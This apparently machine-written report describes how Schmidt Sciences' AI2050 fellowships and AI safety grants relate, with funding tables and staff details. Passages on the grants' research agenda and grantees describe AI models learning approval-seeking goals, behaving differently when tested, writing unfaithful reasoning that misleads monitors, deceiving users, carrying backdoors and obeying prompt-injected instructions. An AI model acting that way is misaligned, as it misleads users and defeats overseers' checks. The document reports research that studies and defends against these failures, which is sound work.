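# Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants, the AI2050 fellowship and its other AI funding: how the programs relate

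## How Schmidt Sciences organizes its AI funding

Schmidt Sciences is a nonprofit that funds scientific research. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded it in 2024. It lists five centers on its home page: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and Science Systems, which supports researchers in many disciplines. The first, the AI Center, makes project grants for technical research on AI safety through a program now called Science of Trustworthy AI ("the safety grants" for short). It also awards fellowships through AI2050, whose fellows work on a published list of problems that must be solved for AI to have benefited society by 2050. Smaller programs fund AI in the humanities and studies of AI and jobs. The Center's staff also help grantees obtain compute, meaning the processors, storage and networking that AI research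 needs.

The Schmidts wrote in Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report* that they founded the organization partly "to pursue AI for good" and to build scientific infrastructure, including computing power, talent and laboratories. Eric Schmidt co-chairs AI2050, and Stuart Feldman, the president and chief scientist, leads Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Science Fellows is a separate program, started in 2018, for early-career scientists who move into a new discipline.

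### From Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences

Before 2024 the Schmidts funded science through Schmidt Futures, which Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes as a for-profit initiative with money from a charitable foundation. AI2050 began there in 2022 and published the first version of its Hard Problems list that year to guide its funding. In a March 2024 announcement of new fellows, Schmidt Sciences (2024) credited the idea for AI2050 to Eric Schmidt and his co-chair James Manyika, and put the couple's commitment at $125 million over five years. Manyika is a senior vice president at Google, according to a December 2024 release from Schmidt Sciences (2024).

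Axios reported the launch of the new charity in January 2024. In its March announcement, Schmidt Sciences described itself as having "evolved from the core science work" of Schmidt Futures over the previous five years. The move changed little for AI2050 besides its parent organization; the co-chairs, the pledge and the list all stayed. The 19 early-career fellows in the March announcement formed the 2023 cohort, so they were named under Schmidt Sciences for a year when the program belonged to Schmidt Futures. Other items in the organization's archive may blur the two institutions in a similar way. In a January 2022 headline in its *News and Updates*, for example, the University of Cambridge partners with "Schmidt Sciences", two years before the organization existed.

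The fellowship funded AI safety work before the Center had a separate program for it. The 2023 cohort's projects included work on aligning advanced AI with human values, making models more robust, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The Center launched AI Safety Science in February 2025 with $10 million, and the humanities institute followed in April. By November 2025, staff were calling the safety program Trustworthy AI.

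### The three focus areas

The clearest official account of how the Center divides its work comes from its job advertisements. A March 27, 2026 posting for a communications manager lists three focus areas (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). AI for Science uses AI to speed up discovery by improving how scientists form hypotheses, run experiments and analyze data. Science of AI studies how to understand and control AI systems, both to manage the risks of advanced AI and to make AI more reliable where companies have little commercial reason to do so. It includes two existing programs, AI2050 and Science of Trustworthy AI. Beneficial AI provides "scientific foundations and datasets" for understanding how AI affects people. It includes AI at Work, a program on the labor market, and the Humanities and AI Virtual Institute.

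Schmidt Sciences officially classes both the AI2050 fellowship and the safety grants as research on AI itself, as distinct from research that uses AI. The same argument, that the market leaves gaps, applies to both. The Center groups safety with reliability, as one science with two uses, rather than treating it as a separate area.

The table shows how the main programs fit this scheme. Most of its dates and amounts come from headlines in the Schmidt Sciences news archive.

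| Program | Start | Type of award | Announced money | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 | 2022, under Schmidt Futures | Fellowships; invited nominators propose candidates | $125 million over five years | Science of AI |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | February 2025, as AI Safety Science | Project grants | $10 million at launch | Science of AI |
| AI Agents | Pilot, by spring 2026 | Project grants | Up to $10 million in a joint call with the safety grants and outside partners (June 2026) | Science of AI, as an exploratory program |
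| Humanities and AI Virtual Institute | April 2025 | Research grants | $11 million (December 2025); $10 million for AI and humanities (October 2026) | Beneficial AI |
| AI at Work | By November 2025 | Research grants | Over $3 million (January 2026) | Beneficial AI |
| AI in Science postdoctoral fellowships | Before 2024, under Schmidt Futures | Fellowships at partner universities | $148 million | None; the news archive puts it under Science Systems |

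These sums are of different kinds. The AI2050 figure is a pledge, which averages $25 million a year. The figure for the agents call is a maximum shared by several funders, and those for the humanities and for jobs are awards. The largest figure in the table is for a program outside the Center, which UC San Diego, one of the partner universities, announced as a $148 million initiative to get postdoctoral researchers using AI. The three focus areas cover only the programs the Center runs, not everything the Schmidts spend on AI.

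Schmidt Sciences did not explain in its postings how AI2050 and the safety grants differ in the area they share, or which should fund a given piece of research. AI2050 supports people and the safety grants support projects, but that is a difference in method. A researcher with a good idea about interpretability could plausibly seek funding from either.

AI2050 also seems to span all three areas, although it is administered under one. Its 2023 fellows came from economics, political science and religion studies as well as computer science, and some proposed using AI to analyze energy storage and greenhouse gas emissions. By the Center's definitions, those proposals belong in AI for Science, and some of the economists probably belong in Beneficial AI. The newest cohort's work also crosses these areas. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reported in October 2026 that the senior fellow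 Bernhard Schölkopf will build models that can simulate actions and support scientific discovery.

The boundary between AI for Science and Beneficial AI is no firmer. The humanities institute sits under Beneficial AI, although it pays scholars to use AI as a research tool, as AI for Science does for laboratories. AI for Science comes first on the list of areas, but in March it was mostly a plan, and the posting that month named no existing program under it. Earlier that winter, *Senior Program Scientist, AI and Advanced Computing Institute* had listed two "exploratory" programs there, on computer hardware beyond the transistor and on AI for scientific simulation.

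### Goals, slides and focus areas compared

The Center has also described itself in another way. On its public web page, Schmidt Sciences' *AI & Advanced Computing*, it sets out four goals:

- to advance the science of AI, so that systems become more robust, reliable and safe;
- to enable AI to contribute to the greatest scientific challenges;
- to foster research platforms such as datasets, experiments, evaluations and models;
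- to help a global community of AI researchers grow.

The goal about robust and safe systems matches the Science of AI area, and the goal about scientific challenges matches AI for Science. Platforms and community are ways of working that could support any program. No goal is specific to Beneficial AI. The closest is a remark that the platforms should help measure AI's impacts, which fits the program on jobs but has little to do with the humanities.

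In a version of the page that still used the name AI Safety Science, the Center listed six programs below the goals without matching any of them to a goal. Two of the six don't appear in the postings: the Accelerate Program at Cambridge, which trains young researchers to use machine learning in their own fields, and the ELICSIR Foundation, which supports young computer scientists in Italy. Both are about education, so they fit the goal of building a community but none of the three focus areas, which group the research programs.

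Suhas Mahesh, a program scientist who leads the Center's AI for Science work, showed the four goals again in *Braver, Newer Science* (Mahesh, 2025), a slide deck dated November 19, 2025 and hosted by the US National Academies. Its program slide lists AI at Work, Trustworthy AI, AI2050 and the humanities institute. Trustworthy AI seems to be only a new name for AI Safety Science, because the slide repeats the web page's description of that program, which is to understand the safety properties of systems built on large language models and develop methods for testing them. A column of "explorations" for 2026 next to the programs includes post-transistor hardware, scientific simulation, interpretability and AI benchmarking.

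Mahesh did not use the three focus areas, which appear about two months later in the senior scientist posting. There the Center put his hardware and simulation explorations under AI for Science and interpretability under Science of AI. It dropped benchmarking from the list and added an exploration of how communication evolves among multiple AI agents. The order of events suggests that the Center drew up the focus areas around the turn of 2026 to organize programs it already had. That would explain the vagueness about AI2050, which was four years old by then and had not been designed to fit under one heading.

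This scheme has already had to accommodate work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Research on how agents communicate was classed as exploratory in February 2026 but soon became a pilot with its own program scientist. Schmidt Sciences' advertisement for that post, *Program Scientist, Agents*, states that both Trustworthy AI and AI2050 "feature AI agents as a research focus". This is one of the few places where the Center explicitly acknowledges that the two programs share a subject. In June 2026, a joint call offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, as partners, with support from Google.org. Schmidt Sciences'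 own text for the call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, assigns the work to Science of Trustworthy AI and AI Agents together.

### Shared leadership and staff

The programs share senior leadership. Mark Greaves is executive director of AI and advanced computing, according to his Schmidt Sciences staff biography (*Mark Greaves*, June 2026 version), and the AI2050 team page also lists him as executive director (Schmidt Sciences, *About*, July 2026 version). According to his entry in The Org, a directory of company staff (*Mark Greaves*), he ran AI2050 at Schmidt Futures and then took charge of the whole AI operation in February 2024, although his official biography still gave only the AI2050 title in October 2024. Before joining AI2050, he managed AI research at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

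Michael Belinsky led the safety program when it started in February 2025. Schmidt Sciences' *Mike Belinsky*, a staff biography from May 2025, says he was a director who worked on the AI operation's strategy and program design, after a career advising foundations and developing impact bonds. By February 2026, James Fox had taken over the day-to-day running of the safety grants. According to Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*, he holds an Oxford doctorate in computer science and was research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center. The AI2050 team page lists Belinsky as an advisor to the fellowship, whose director also oversees the safety program.

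Schmidt Sciences calls its AI operation an institute in some job postings and a center in others, and the agents posting uses both names. In January 2026 it advertised for a senior scientist who would report to "the Director of the AI Institute". The agents posting was for a program scientist who would report to "the head of the AI Center". Neither posting named the person in charge. Greaves has the senior title, but Belinsky's title matched the January wording, and it is unclear from the postings which of the two men they refer to.

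Below the leadership, job descriptions also have staff working across programs. Schmidt Sciences' *Associate, AI2050* describes a role that includes measuring the fellowship's results, managing other AI grants and coordinating the whole AI team's weekly meetings. The senior scientist would advise all the existing programs and help assess proposals. In October 2025 the Center advertised for up to four fellows-in-residence, who would be salaried staff in New York, separate from the AI2050 fellows. These recent PhD graduates would spend about half their time on the Center's own work, which could include reading proposals on safety, on AI and science, and on AI and economics. Schmidt Sciences also sought a computing liaison, reporting to the AI Institute's director, to match grantees in every field, from climate to astrophysics, with suitable machines.

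This makes it likely that the people who assess safety proposals know what AI2050 is funding, and vice versa, but it doesn't prove that the programs choose their grantees together. Schmidt Sciences also mixes the two in its publicity. On the AI2050 website, it listed the $10 million in safety grants of February 2025 under the label "AI2050 News".

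## AI2050: fellowships for people working on hard problems in AI

AI2050 asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society, and then to say which problems people solved to bring that about. The program calls this its motivating question, and its working answer is the Hard Problems list.

### The Hard Problems list

*Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (Manyika, 2023) sets out ten problems in four groups. James Manyika, AI2050's co-chair, compiled the list from earlier research and from conversations with people who build AI or study its effects.

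| No. | Group | Problem to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities | Overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI, on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person |
| 2 | Capabilities | Fix faults that cause harm or cost public trust, such as bias, false statements, weak security and decisions nobody can explain |
| 3 | Capabilities | Keep increasingly powerful AI under control and aligned with human aims |
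| 4 | Impact | Use AI to make major progress on a great challenge, for example in health, climate or basic science |
| 5 | Impact | Deal with AI's economic effects, including the future of work and the position of countries that do not lead in AI |
| 6 | Impact | Widen access to AI and participation in its development |
| 7 | Responsibility | Work out how to research and deploy AI responsibly in different settings and cultures |
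| 8 | Responsibility | Manage misuse and rivalry among countries and companies, including autonomous weapons and races that sacrifice safety |
| 9 | Co-evolution | Help governments, schools and other institutions keep up with AI |
| 10 | Co-evolution | Decide what it means to be human once AI has removed the need to strive for a living |

Manyika borrowed the last problem from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who expected that people freed from economic worries would struggle to use their freedom well. Manyika also defined "solve" loosely, to include either a dramatic advance or enough progress to stay ahead of a problem that keeps changing.

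Problem 1 on AI2050's list is to make AI more powerful, which a funder concerned only with safety would probably have left out. AI2050 funds that work alongside research on controlling the resulting AI. Manyika planned to revise the list as AI advanced, but the version on the program's website dates from June 2023. It is still fairly current in one respect, because problems 1 and 3 both mention systems of several interacting AI agents, a subject that some of the newest fellows have taken up.

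### Nomination, terms and the co-chairs

Researchers cannot apply for an AI2050 fellowship. Invited nominators put candidates forward in a closed process, and staff then review them. Schmidt Sciences' advertisement for an AI2050 associate listed managing that review among the duties, along with helping the director of the AI Institute assess candidates internally. Since there is no call for proposals, the Hard Problems list is the main public guide to what the program is meant to fund, but its ten problems are so broad that they exclude very little.

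AI2050 has senior and early-career fellows. Senior fellows are established researchers with ambitious projects that traditional funders tend to avoid. According to AI2050's *Fellows Community*, the program generally reserves five senior awards a year and makes more when the candidates are unusually strong. The seven senior fellows named in 2025 included Dawn Song of Berkeley and Philip Torr of Oxford. Early-career fellows are postdoctoral researchers and faculty who do not yet have tenure. Both tiers are open to people worldwide, although the University of Cambridge counted only eight countries among the 99 fellows named by the end of 2025.

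AI2050 says the work it supports is open-source and published so that society can benefit, and it mentions no exceptions. That could be awkward for some safety research, such as a study that finds a new way to make a model misbehave. Manyika's own list includes publication and open-source release as unsettled questions under problem 7.

Fellows also join a network. *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) describes an annual gathering where they present their work and meet people from other disciplines. Fellows may also receive extra money for joint projects and computing.

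Manyika co-chairs the program with Eric Schmidt while working for Google. *James Manyika* (Nuwer, 2026) gives his title as senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. An executive of a leading AI developer therefore compiled the list that defines what AI2050 can fund. This is a potential conflict of interest because some of the listed problems concern Google directly, such as competition between AI companies and the governance of the most capable systems. The wording doesn't obviously favor Google, since problem 8 lists developers racing at the expense of safety as a risk. AI2050 calls the two men co-chairs but doesn't say whether they approve individual awards.

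### Cohorts and money

AI2050 has named five cohorts since the Schmidts made their $125 million pledge. According to Northeastern University's *Dr Sina Fazelpour Selected as an AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, the first cohort, in 2022, included fifteen early-career fellows at ten universities and one national laboratory. A second cohort followed in 2023. Schmidt Sciences then named 25 fellows in December 2024, five of them senior, and 28 in November 2025. The 2026 cohort also has 28 fellows, six senior and 22 early-career, which brings the total to 127 if nobody has held two fellowships.

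The table gives the announced money for the four most recent cohorts and the averages that follow from it.

| Cohort | Fellows | Announced total | Length of support | Average award | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, early-career only | 19 | Up to $5.5 million | Two years | $289,000 | $145,000 |
| 2024 | 25 | Up to $12 million | Two years | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| 2025 | 28 | More than $18 million | Three years | $643,000 | $214,000 |
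| 2026 | 28 | Up to $16 million | Three years | $571,000 | $190,000 |

The average award grew by about a third between 2024 and 2025, but only because AI2050 began to support fellows for three years instead of two. Schmidt Sciences still described the senior fellowship as a two-year award in June 2025, so the change came with that autumn's cohort. The average award per year of support fell in 2025 and again in 2026, and is now about a fifth lower than in 2024. The 2023 figure isn't comparable because it leaves out the senior fellows, who receive much more.

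The philosopher David Danks, a 2026 senior fellow, will receive $1 million over three years, according to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. If the other five senior fellows of 2026 have the same terms, the six will receive $6 million of the $16 million. That leaves about $455,000 for each early-career fellow, or $152,000 a year. Earlier early-career awards were up to $300,000 over two years, or $150,000 a year, according to a notice credited to Schmidt Futures. The annual amount for early-career fellows has therefore hardly changed, and the fall in the average probably came mostly from the senior tier. If the $300,000 maximum still applied in 2024, the five senior fellows that year had about $1.2 million each over two years. These figures are rough because most of the announced totals are maximums.

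The four totals in the table add up to $51.5 million, but they omit the 2022 cohort and the 2023 senior fellows. Based on the count of 99 fellows named by 2025, the missing awards went to 15 early-career and 12 senior fellows, who would have received between $16 million and $19 million at the rates above. That brings all the fellowships to about $70 million, a little over half the pledge. The rest may have paid for collaborations, computing, events and staff, or the program may not have committed it yet.

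The five-year pledge period, counted from 2022, ends in 2027, and the 2026 cohort is the fifth. That cohort's awards run until about 2029, so AI2050 will still be supporting fellows after the pledge period ends. As of early December 2026, Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have announced a second pledge or said whether there will be a 2027 cohort.

### How much of AI2050 is safety research

AI2050 labels fellows by the four groups of the Hard Problems list. AI2050's page *Juan Carlos Perdomo*, for example, lists the project of a 2026 fellow at New York University under "Responsibility". The labels are little help in finding safety research, because the Capabilities group includes problems 1, 2 and 3. A fellow in that group could be making AI more powerful or trying to keep it under control.

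It is more useful to sort projects by their main intended output. Safety and reliability projects mainly aim to produce ways to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect when they don't. AI for science projects mainly aim to produce knowledge in another field or tools for research in that field. The "other" category includes work on making AI more capable and on AI's effects on society. The table sorts twelve of the 28 projects in the 2026 cohort this way.

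| Category | Fellows | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francis Bach, Andrea Bajcsy, Daniel Fried | 5 |
| AI for science | Akari Asai, Chris Maddison, Sendhil Mullainathan | 3 |
| Other | Alex Damian, David Danks, Juan Carlos Perdomo, Bernhard Schölkopf | 4 |

Bach, a senior fellow at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, wants to audit AI systems from the outside. These systems increasingly use tools, plan experiments and recommend actions, and somebody has to judge when such steps are justified. According to ELLIS, Bach will build a separate layer that compares a system's observed behavior and its results in controlled tests with safety constraints that people have written down. The layer would then assess whether the evidence supports an action, whether the system needs more information first, or whether it should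 defer.

Abdelnabi, who leads a research group in Tübingen, studies what happens when AI agents trust each other too much. If one agent accepts whatever another sends it, an attacker who deceives the sender may be able to reach the recipient and any private data it holds. Abdelnabi plans several layers of defense: safeguards in the system's design, agents that learn to reason about trust, and policies that limit what agents can do. In a related project, Fried, at Carnegie Mellon University, is looking for ways for teams of agents to communicate on the basis of explicit plans and to check one another's commitments in a form that people can follow.

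Bajcsy, also at Carnegie Mellon, works on robots. Companies and laboratories now train general-purpose control models for robots on huge datasets that outsiders cannot inspect. The robots can behave unpredictably once they are in use, and their mistakes can injure people. According to Kohlhaas, Bajcsy will develop methods for steering robots so that they interpret instructions properly, predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help.

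Andriushchenko's project is about measuring what AI systems can do and the risks they pose. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* also lists him under Science of Trustworthy AI, so he is one of the people in both programs.

Maddison's project has a quite different purpose, which is to get new medicines sooner. The most valuable data in drug discovery are scarce because they are expensive to verify. University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* describes a plan for AI methods that learn from many kinds of scientific measurement and make better use of existing data. The methods would need to be reliable, as any scientific instrument does, but reliability is a means to that end. Asai's agents, which are to search the literature, work with laboratory equipment and weigh scientific claims against the evidence,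 fall into the same category for the same reason. So does the work of Mullainathan, an economist and computer scientist. Moore and Halpern (2026), in *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, summarized it as turning patterns that AI can detect into theories that researchers can test.

Several of the twelve could reasonably go elsewhere. Perdomo is developing the theory behind AI systems that help public institutions decide who gets scarce resources, such as job training or a doctor's time, and wants those systems to be fair and trustworthy as well as efficient. Danks is studying how people shape AI around their values and how AI changes those values in return, which he describes as alignment research. Both projects are in "other" because they are mainly about institutions and people, but a broader definition of safety would include them and raise the safety count from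 five to seven. Schölkopf's models of cause and effect, which are meant to learn by acting and experimenting, could count as AI for science. Damian's project, on training models effectively, is the only clear case of research on AI itself with no particular link to safety or science.

At least five of the 28 projects, or 18 percent, are on safety and reliability. The true share is probably higher, since sixteen projects remain unsorted, but the five in twelve among the sorted projects is a poor estimate of it. All five safety projects come from Carnegie Mellon and the ELLIS network, and none of the five sorted projects at MIT, Toronto, Virginia and New York University is on safety, so a different selection of universities could easily give another result. The five projects have one senior and four early-career awards, which total about $2.8 million over three years at the estimated rates.

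The 2025 cohort seems to have been similarly mixed. Cambridge named three themes for it: building AI scientists, making models safer and more trustworthy, and improving AI for biology and medicine. The first and third are AI for science. Safety research and AI for science can also be close. Miles Cranmer, Cambridge's own fellow that year, studies what AI models have learned from physics data. Safety researchers also do this kind of interpretability research, but he does it to find physical laws that scientists have missed.

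Schmidt's public remarks have emphasized risk more since then. In 2025 he called AI "underhyped", above all in its potential to benefit humanity. A year later he praised researchers who "confront risks before they become crises", though he still presented safety as a condition for scientific discovery and human progress. Two quotations from press releases are weak evidence of a change in what the program funds.

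## The safety grants and where they overlap with AI2050

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences awarded $10 million to 27 projects in the first round of its safety grants, an average of about $370,000 each. It wanted practical ways to test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so that the models would do less harm and make fewer errors. Michael Belinsky, who led the program, said in its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) that philanthropists, AI companies and governments all underfund this science.

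### The first two rounds

The first grantees included people with very different views of AI. Yoshua Bengio of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, is known for warning about extreme risks, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon sits on OpenAI's board. Two of the 27 projects went to computer scientists at the University of Illinois (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*).

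Schmidt Sciences' web page for the program, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists the projects' titles but not the researchers' names. Twelve of the 27 titles refer to AI agents, and five of those are about systems of several agents, so the program was funding multi-agent safety well before the joint call of June 2026. Other projects study the tests used to evaluate models. Two of them deal with contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data, so that a high score no longer means much.

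The second round was an open call on a single subject, inference-time compute, which is the computing power a model uses while it answers. Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training bigger ones on more data. They then found that a model also does better if it uses more inference-time compute to work through a problem in steps and check them. Models built around this method are called reasoning models. In *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), Schmidt Sciences asked applicants to identify the most critical technical safety problem or opportunity created by this change and explain how they would address it.

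Applicants had until April 30, 2025 to answer in 500 words or fewer, and staff then invited some to write full proposals. Each project could receive up to $500,000 and last 12 to 18 months. Schmidt Sciences ruled out research on policy and governance, as well as safety research unrelated to inference-time compute. It judged proposals partly on novelty and the applicant's track record.

The program's page lists twenty projects from this round. At least five are about whether people can read and trust the reasoning a model writes out before answering. If that text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, someone monitoring it for signs of trouble may be falsely reassured. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study whether models reason toward conclusions they already favor,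 as people often do. Twenty awards of that size would cost $6 million, and twenty at the maximum would cost $10 million. The first two rounds together therefore came to about $20 million at most, compared with roughly $70 million for all the AI2050 fellowships so far.

The program's new name, Science of Trustworthy AI, sounds milder than AI Safety Science, but the research agenda that followed focuses more on advanced AI escaping human control than the first round did. Schmidt Sciences doesn't seem to have explained the change.

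### The 2026 request for proposals

The third round is much more ambitious. Its request for proposals (RFP), with a deadline of May 17, 2026, covers research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Schmidt Sciences set out the RFP's three aims at length in a research agenda.

The first aim is to characterize and forecast misalignment. The agenda defines a system's "goal" as whatever its behavior reliably steers toward, including under pressure or in conditions that differ from its training. A model can learn the wrong goal because developers rewarded the wrong thing (misspecification), or because several goals fit the training equally well and the model learned one that nobody intended (underspecification). For example, a model trained to be helpful might instead learn to seek the user's approval, which produces much the same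 behavior until a user wants to hear something false. Schmidt Sciences wants to know when and why models learn such substitute goals, and whether early signs could let researchers predict failures before a system is in use.

The second aim is to develop measurements and interventions that work beyond the cases in which researchers tried them. A good safety test needs construct validity (it measures the property it is supposed to measure) and predictive validity (its results predict behavior in real use). It should also stay informative after developers start training models to pass it. This is hard because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The agenda cites work on that problem by Sahar Abdelnabi, whom AI2050 named a fellow later in the year. Schmidt Sciences is also looking for interventions that change what a model has learned, since a model can learn to say the right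 things without changing more deeply.

Both kinds of work depend on somebody being able to tell whether a system's output is correct and safe. The third aim covers cases where nobody can, either because the AI is better at the task than its supervisors or because many agents are interacting. One approach is amplified oversight, in which people or weaker models get help to supervise a stronger one. Supervisors might divide a task into parts that are easier to check, or have two models argue opposite sides to expose each other's mistakes. Most of this research had been theoretical, and Schmidt Sciences wants experiments that show when the methods work and when they fail. It is interested in oversight both during training, when the supervisor's feedback shapes what the model learns, and after deployment, when the supervisor has to verify or limit what the system does.

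Applicants could request up to $1 million (Tier 1) or $1 million to more than $5 million (Tier 2), either for one to three years. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 proposals and would prefer collaborations among several lead researchers and laboratories. It was also considering grouping projects under the third aim to speed up experiments on overseeing superhuman systems. It argues on the program's page that large safety projects need more computing power, time and varied expertise than academics usually have, while companies have weak incentives to do basic safety research that won't improve their products.

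Staff and outside reviewers judge the proposals on six criteria: fit with the agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and value for money. Both tiers use the same criteria, but the bar is higher for Tier 2, which prioritizes projects that are clearly a main focus for the people leading them. This should disadvantage proposals in which a famous researcher is named as a lead but leaves the work to others.

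The RFP also lists common reasons proposals fail, including offering a new benchmark or evaluation without a credible argument that it is valid. The program had funded several benchmarks in its first round, so this warning seems to come from experience, although one of those projects was a toolkit for making benchmarks more valid. Applicants also had to say what researchers would learn if the project failed.

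Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants in summer 2026, but no list of winners seems to be public as of early December. The program's page still showed only the first two rounds on September 20, and the news on Schmidt Sciences' front page in mid-November included no safety awards. It is therefore unclear how many projects won or whether most of the money went to Tier 2, as intended.

### Related calls

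Schmidt Sciences funds similar research in three other ways. The first is a pilot program on interpretability, with awards of $300,000 to $1 million. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition to detect deception by language models, such as knowingly giving a user harmful advice. Red teams compete against blue teams, which do not know in advance which deceptive behaviors they are looking for. This is a stricter test than most interpretability research faces, because finding something inside a model is much easier when you already know it is there.

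The second is the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Schmidt Sciences joined it in 2025 and presented this as building on its own safety program. The Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7 percent of all applications. Schmidt Sciences' share of the money does not appear to be public.

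The third is the June 2026 joint call with Google DeepMind and other partners, worth up to $10 million. Most multi-agent systems today are teams of agents that work for one person or company. The call covers interactions among agents with many different owners, since a group of agents can go wrong even if each is safe on its own. Schmidt Sciences expects market forces to solve some of these problems and wants to fund research on the others, including ways to monitor and control large networks of agents. It is unclear how much each partner is contributing, and the news on Schmidt Sciences' front page had not mentioned any awards from the call by mid-November.

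### How the grants compare with AI2050

| | AI2050 | Safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of support | A person, who proposes a project | A project, with a team to carry it out |
| Entry | Closed nomination | Open calls in 2025 and 2026 |
| Scope | Ten hard problems, from AI capabilities to the meaning of human life | Technical research on the safety of advanced AI |
| Size | About $1 million for a senior fellow and an estimated $455,000 for an early-career fellow (2026) | $370,000 on average (first round); up to $500,000 (second); up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million (2026) |
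| Length | Three years | 12 to 18 months (second round); one to three years (2026) |

The most important difference is probably how researchers enter each program. A researcher whom no nominator knows cannot get into AI2050, but can apply for a safety grant if they work at a university, national laboratory or nonprofit anywhere in the world. In the 2025 call, Schmidt Sciences particularly encouraged collaborations outside North America and Western Europe. However, the open calls' 10 percent cap on overhead may put some universities off, since it is far below what American universities usually charge the federal government.

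The distinction between funding people and funding projects is not sharp, because AI2050 gives its fellows money for specific projects and the safety program's reviewers consider the people as well as the idea. But the awards differ in size and length, so they suit different kinds of work. An early-career fellow has about $150,000 a year, enough to pay for a small amount of help over a fairly long period. A team with the maximum award in the 2025 call had at least twice that per year, for half the time or less. A Tier 2 grant starts at about the size of a senior fellowship and can be more than five times as large, so it could support several laboratories working on one problem.

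The topics of the safety grants fall within AI2050's Hard Problems list. The RFP's first aim corresponds to problem 3, on keeping powerful AI under control and aligned with human goals. The second aim falls partly under problem 3 and partly under problem 2, which covers faults such as weak security and decisions that nobody can explain. Overseeing superhuman systems, in the third aim, also falls under problem 3, as does the multi-agent work.

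Only AI2050 targets the other eight problems, which are making AI more capable (problem 1) and problems 4 to 10, on AI's uses, its effects on society and how people govern it. A few safety projects touch on these. One first-round project deals with cybersecurity, which is relevant to misuse, and the 2026 agenda includes a question about preserving human agency. But their approach is technical, so a political scientist who studies an AI arms race would have little chance of a safety grant, though they could be an AI2050 fellow.

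The safety grants overlap with AI2050 on problems 2 and 3, which AI2050 funded first. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, a 2023 fellow, is building AI systems that help people understand other AI systems. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* lists his hard problem as "Alignment", a more specific label than the group names used for the newest fellows. Adam Gleave, a 2025 fellow who runs the safety research organization FAR.AI, is working on hidden backdoors in models and on unintended misalignment. His project uses red teams and blue teams, according to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, much as the interpretability pilot does. Either project could have been proposed under the 2026 RFP.

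### Researchers with both awards

The programs also share some grantees. A June 2026 version of Schmidt Sciences' awardee page lists 59 people as recipients of safety grants. Only one of them, Dawn Song, is also on AI2050's official list of fellows from 2022 to 2025. Two others, Andrea Bajcsy and Maksym Andriushchenko, are in the 2026 cohort. A fourth AI2050 fellow, Florian Tramèr, isn't on the awardee page, but Schmidt Sciences calls him a safety awardee in its *2025 Impact Report*.

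| Researcher | Institution | AI2050 cohort | Evidence of a safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley | 2025, senior | Awardee page |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | 2026, early-career | Awardee page |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Carnegie Mellon University | 2026, early-career | Awardee page |
| Florian Tramèr | ETH Zürich | 2026 | *2025 Impact Report* |

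Bajcsy's two awards are probably for related work. Her fellowship, as Kohlhaas reported, is for methods of steering robots safely. Only one of the 47 projects listed on the safety program's page has robotics in its title. That project, INSPECT, is about the safety of robots that reason in steps before they act. It would fit her research, but it may belong to another robotics researcher among the safety grantees, such as Sergey Levine.

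Tramèr works on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reads and obeys them. In 2025 he and his collaborators built CaMeL, which controls how an agent reads data and what it may do with that data. Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* credits CaMeL with resisting nearly all known attacks of this kind. ELLIS announced his and Andriushchenko's fellowships together in October 2026.

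Four is a minimum, because university and network announcements name 19 of the 28 fellows in the 2026 cohort, and the other nine could include more safety grantees. None of the eight fellows whom Moore and Halpern named is on the safety list. The awardee page is also incomplete. It omits Kolter, one of the best-known grantees in the first round, and Steinhardt.

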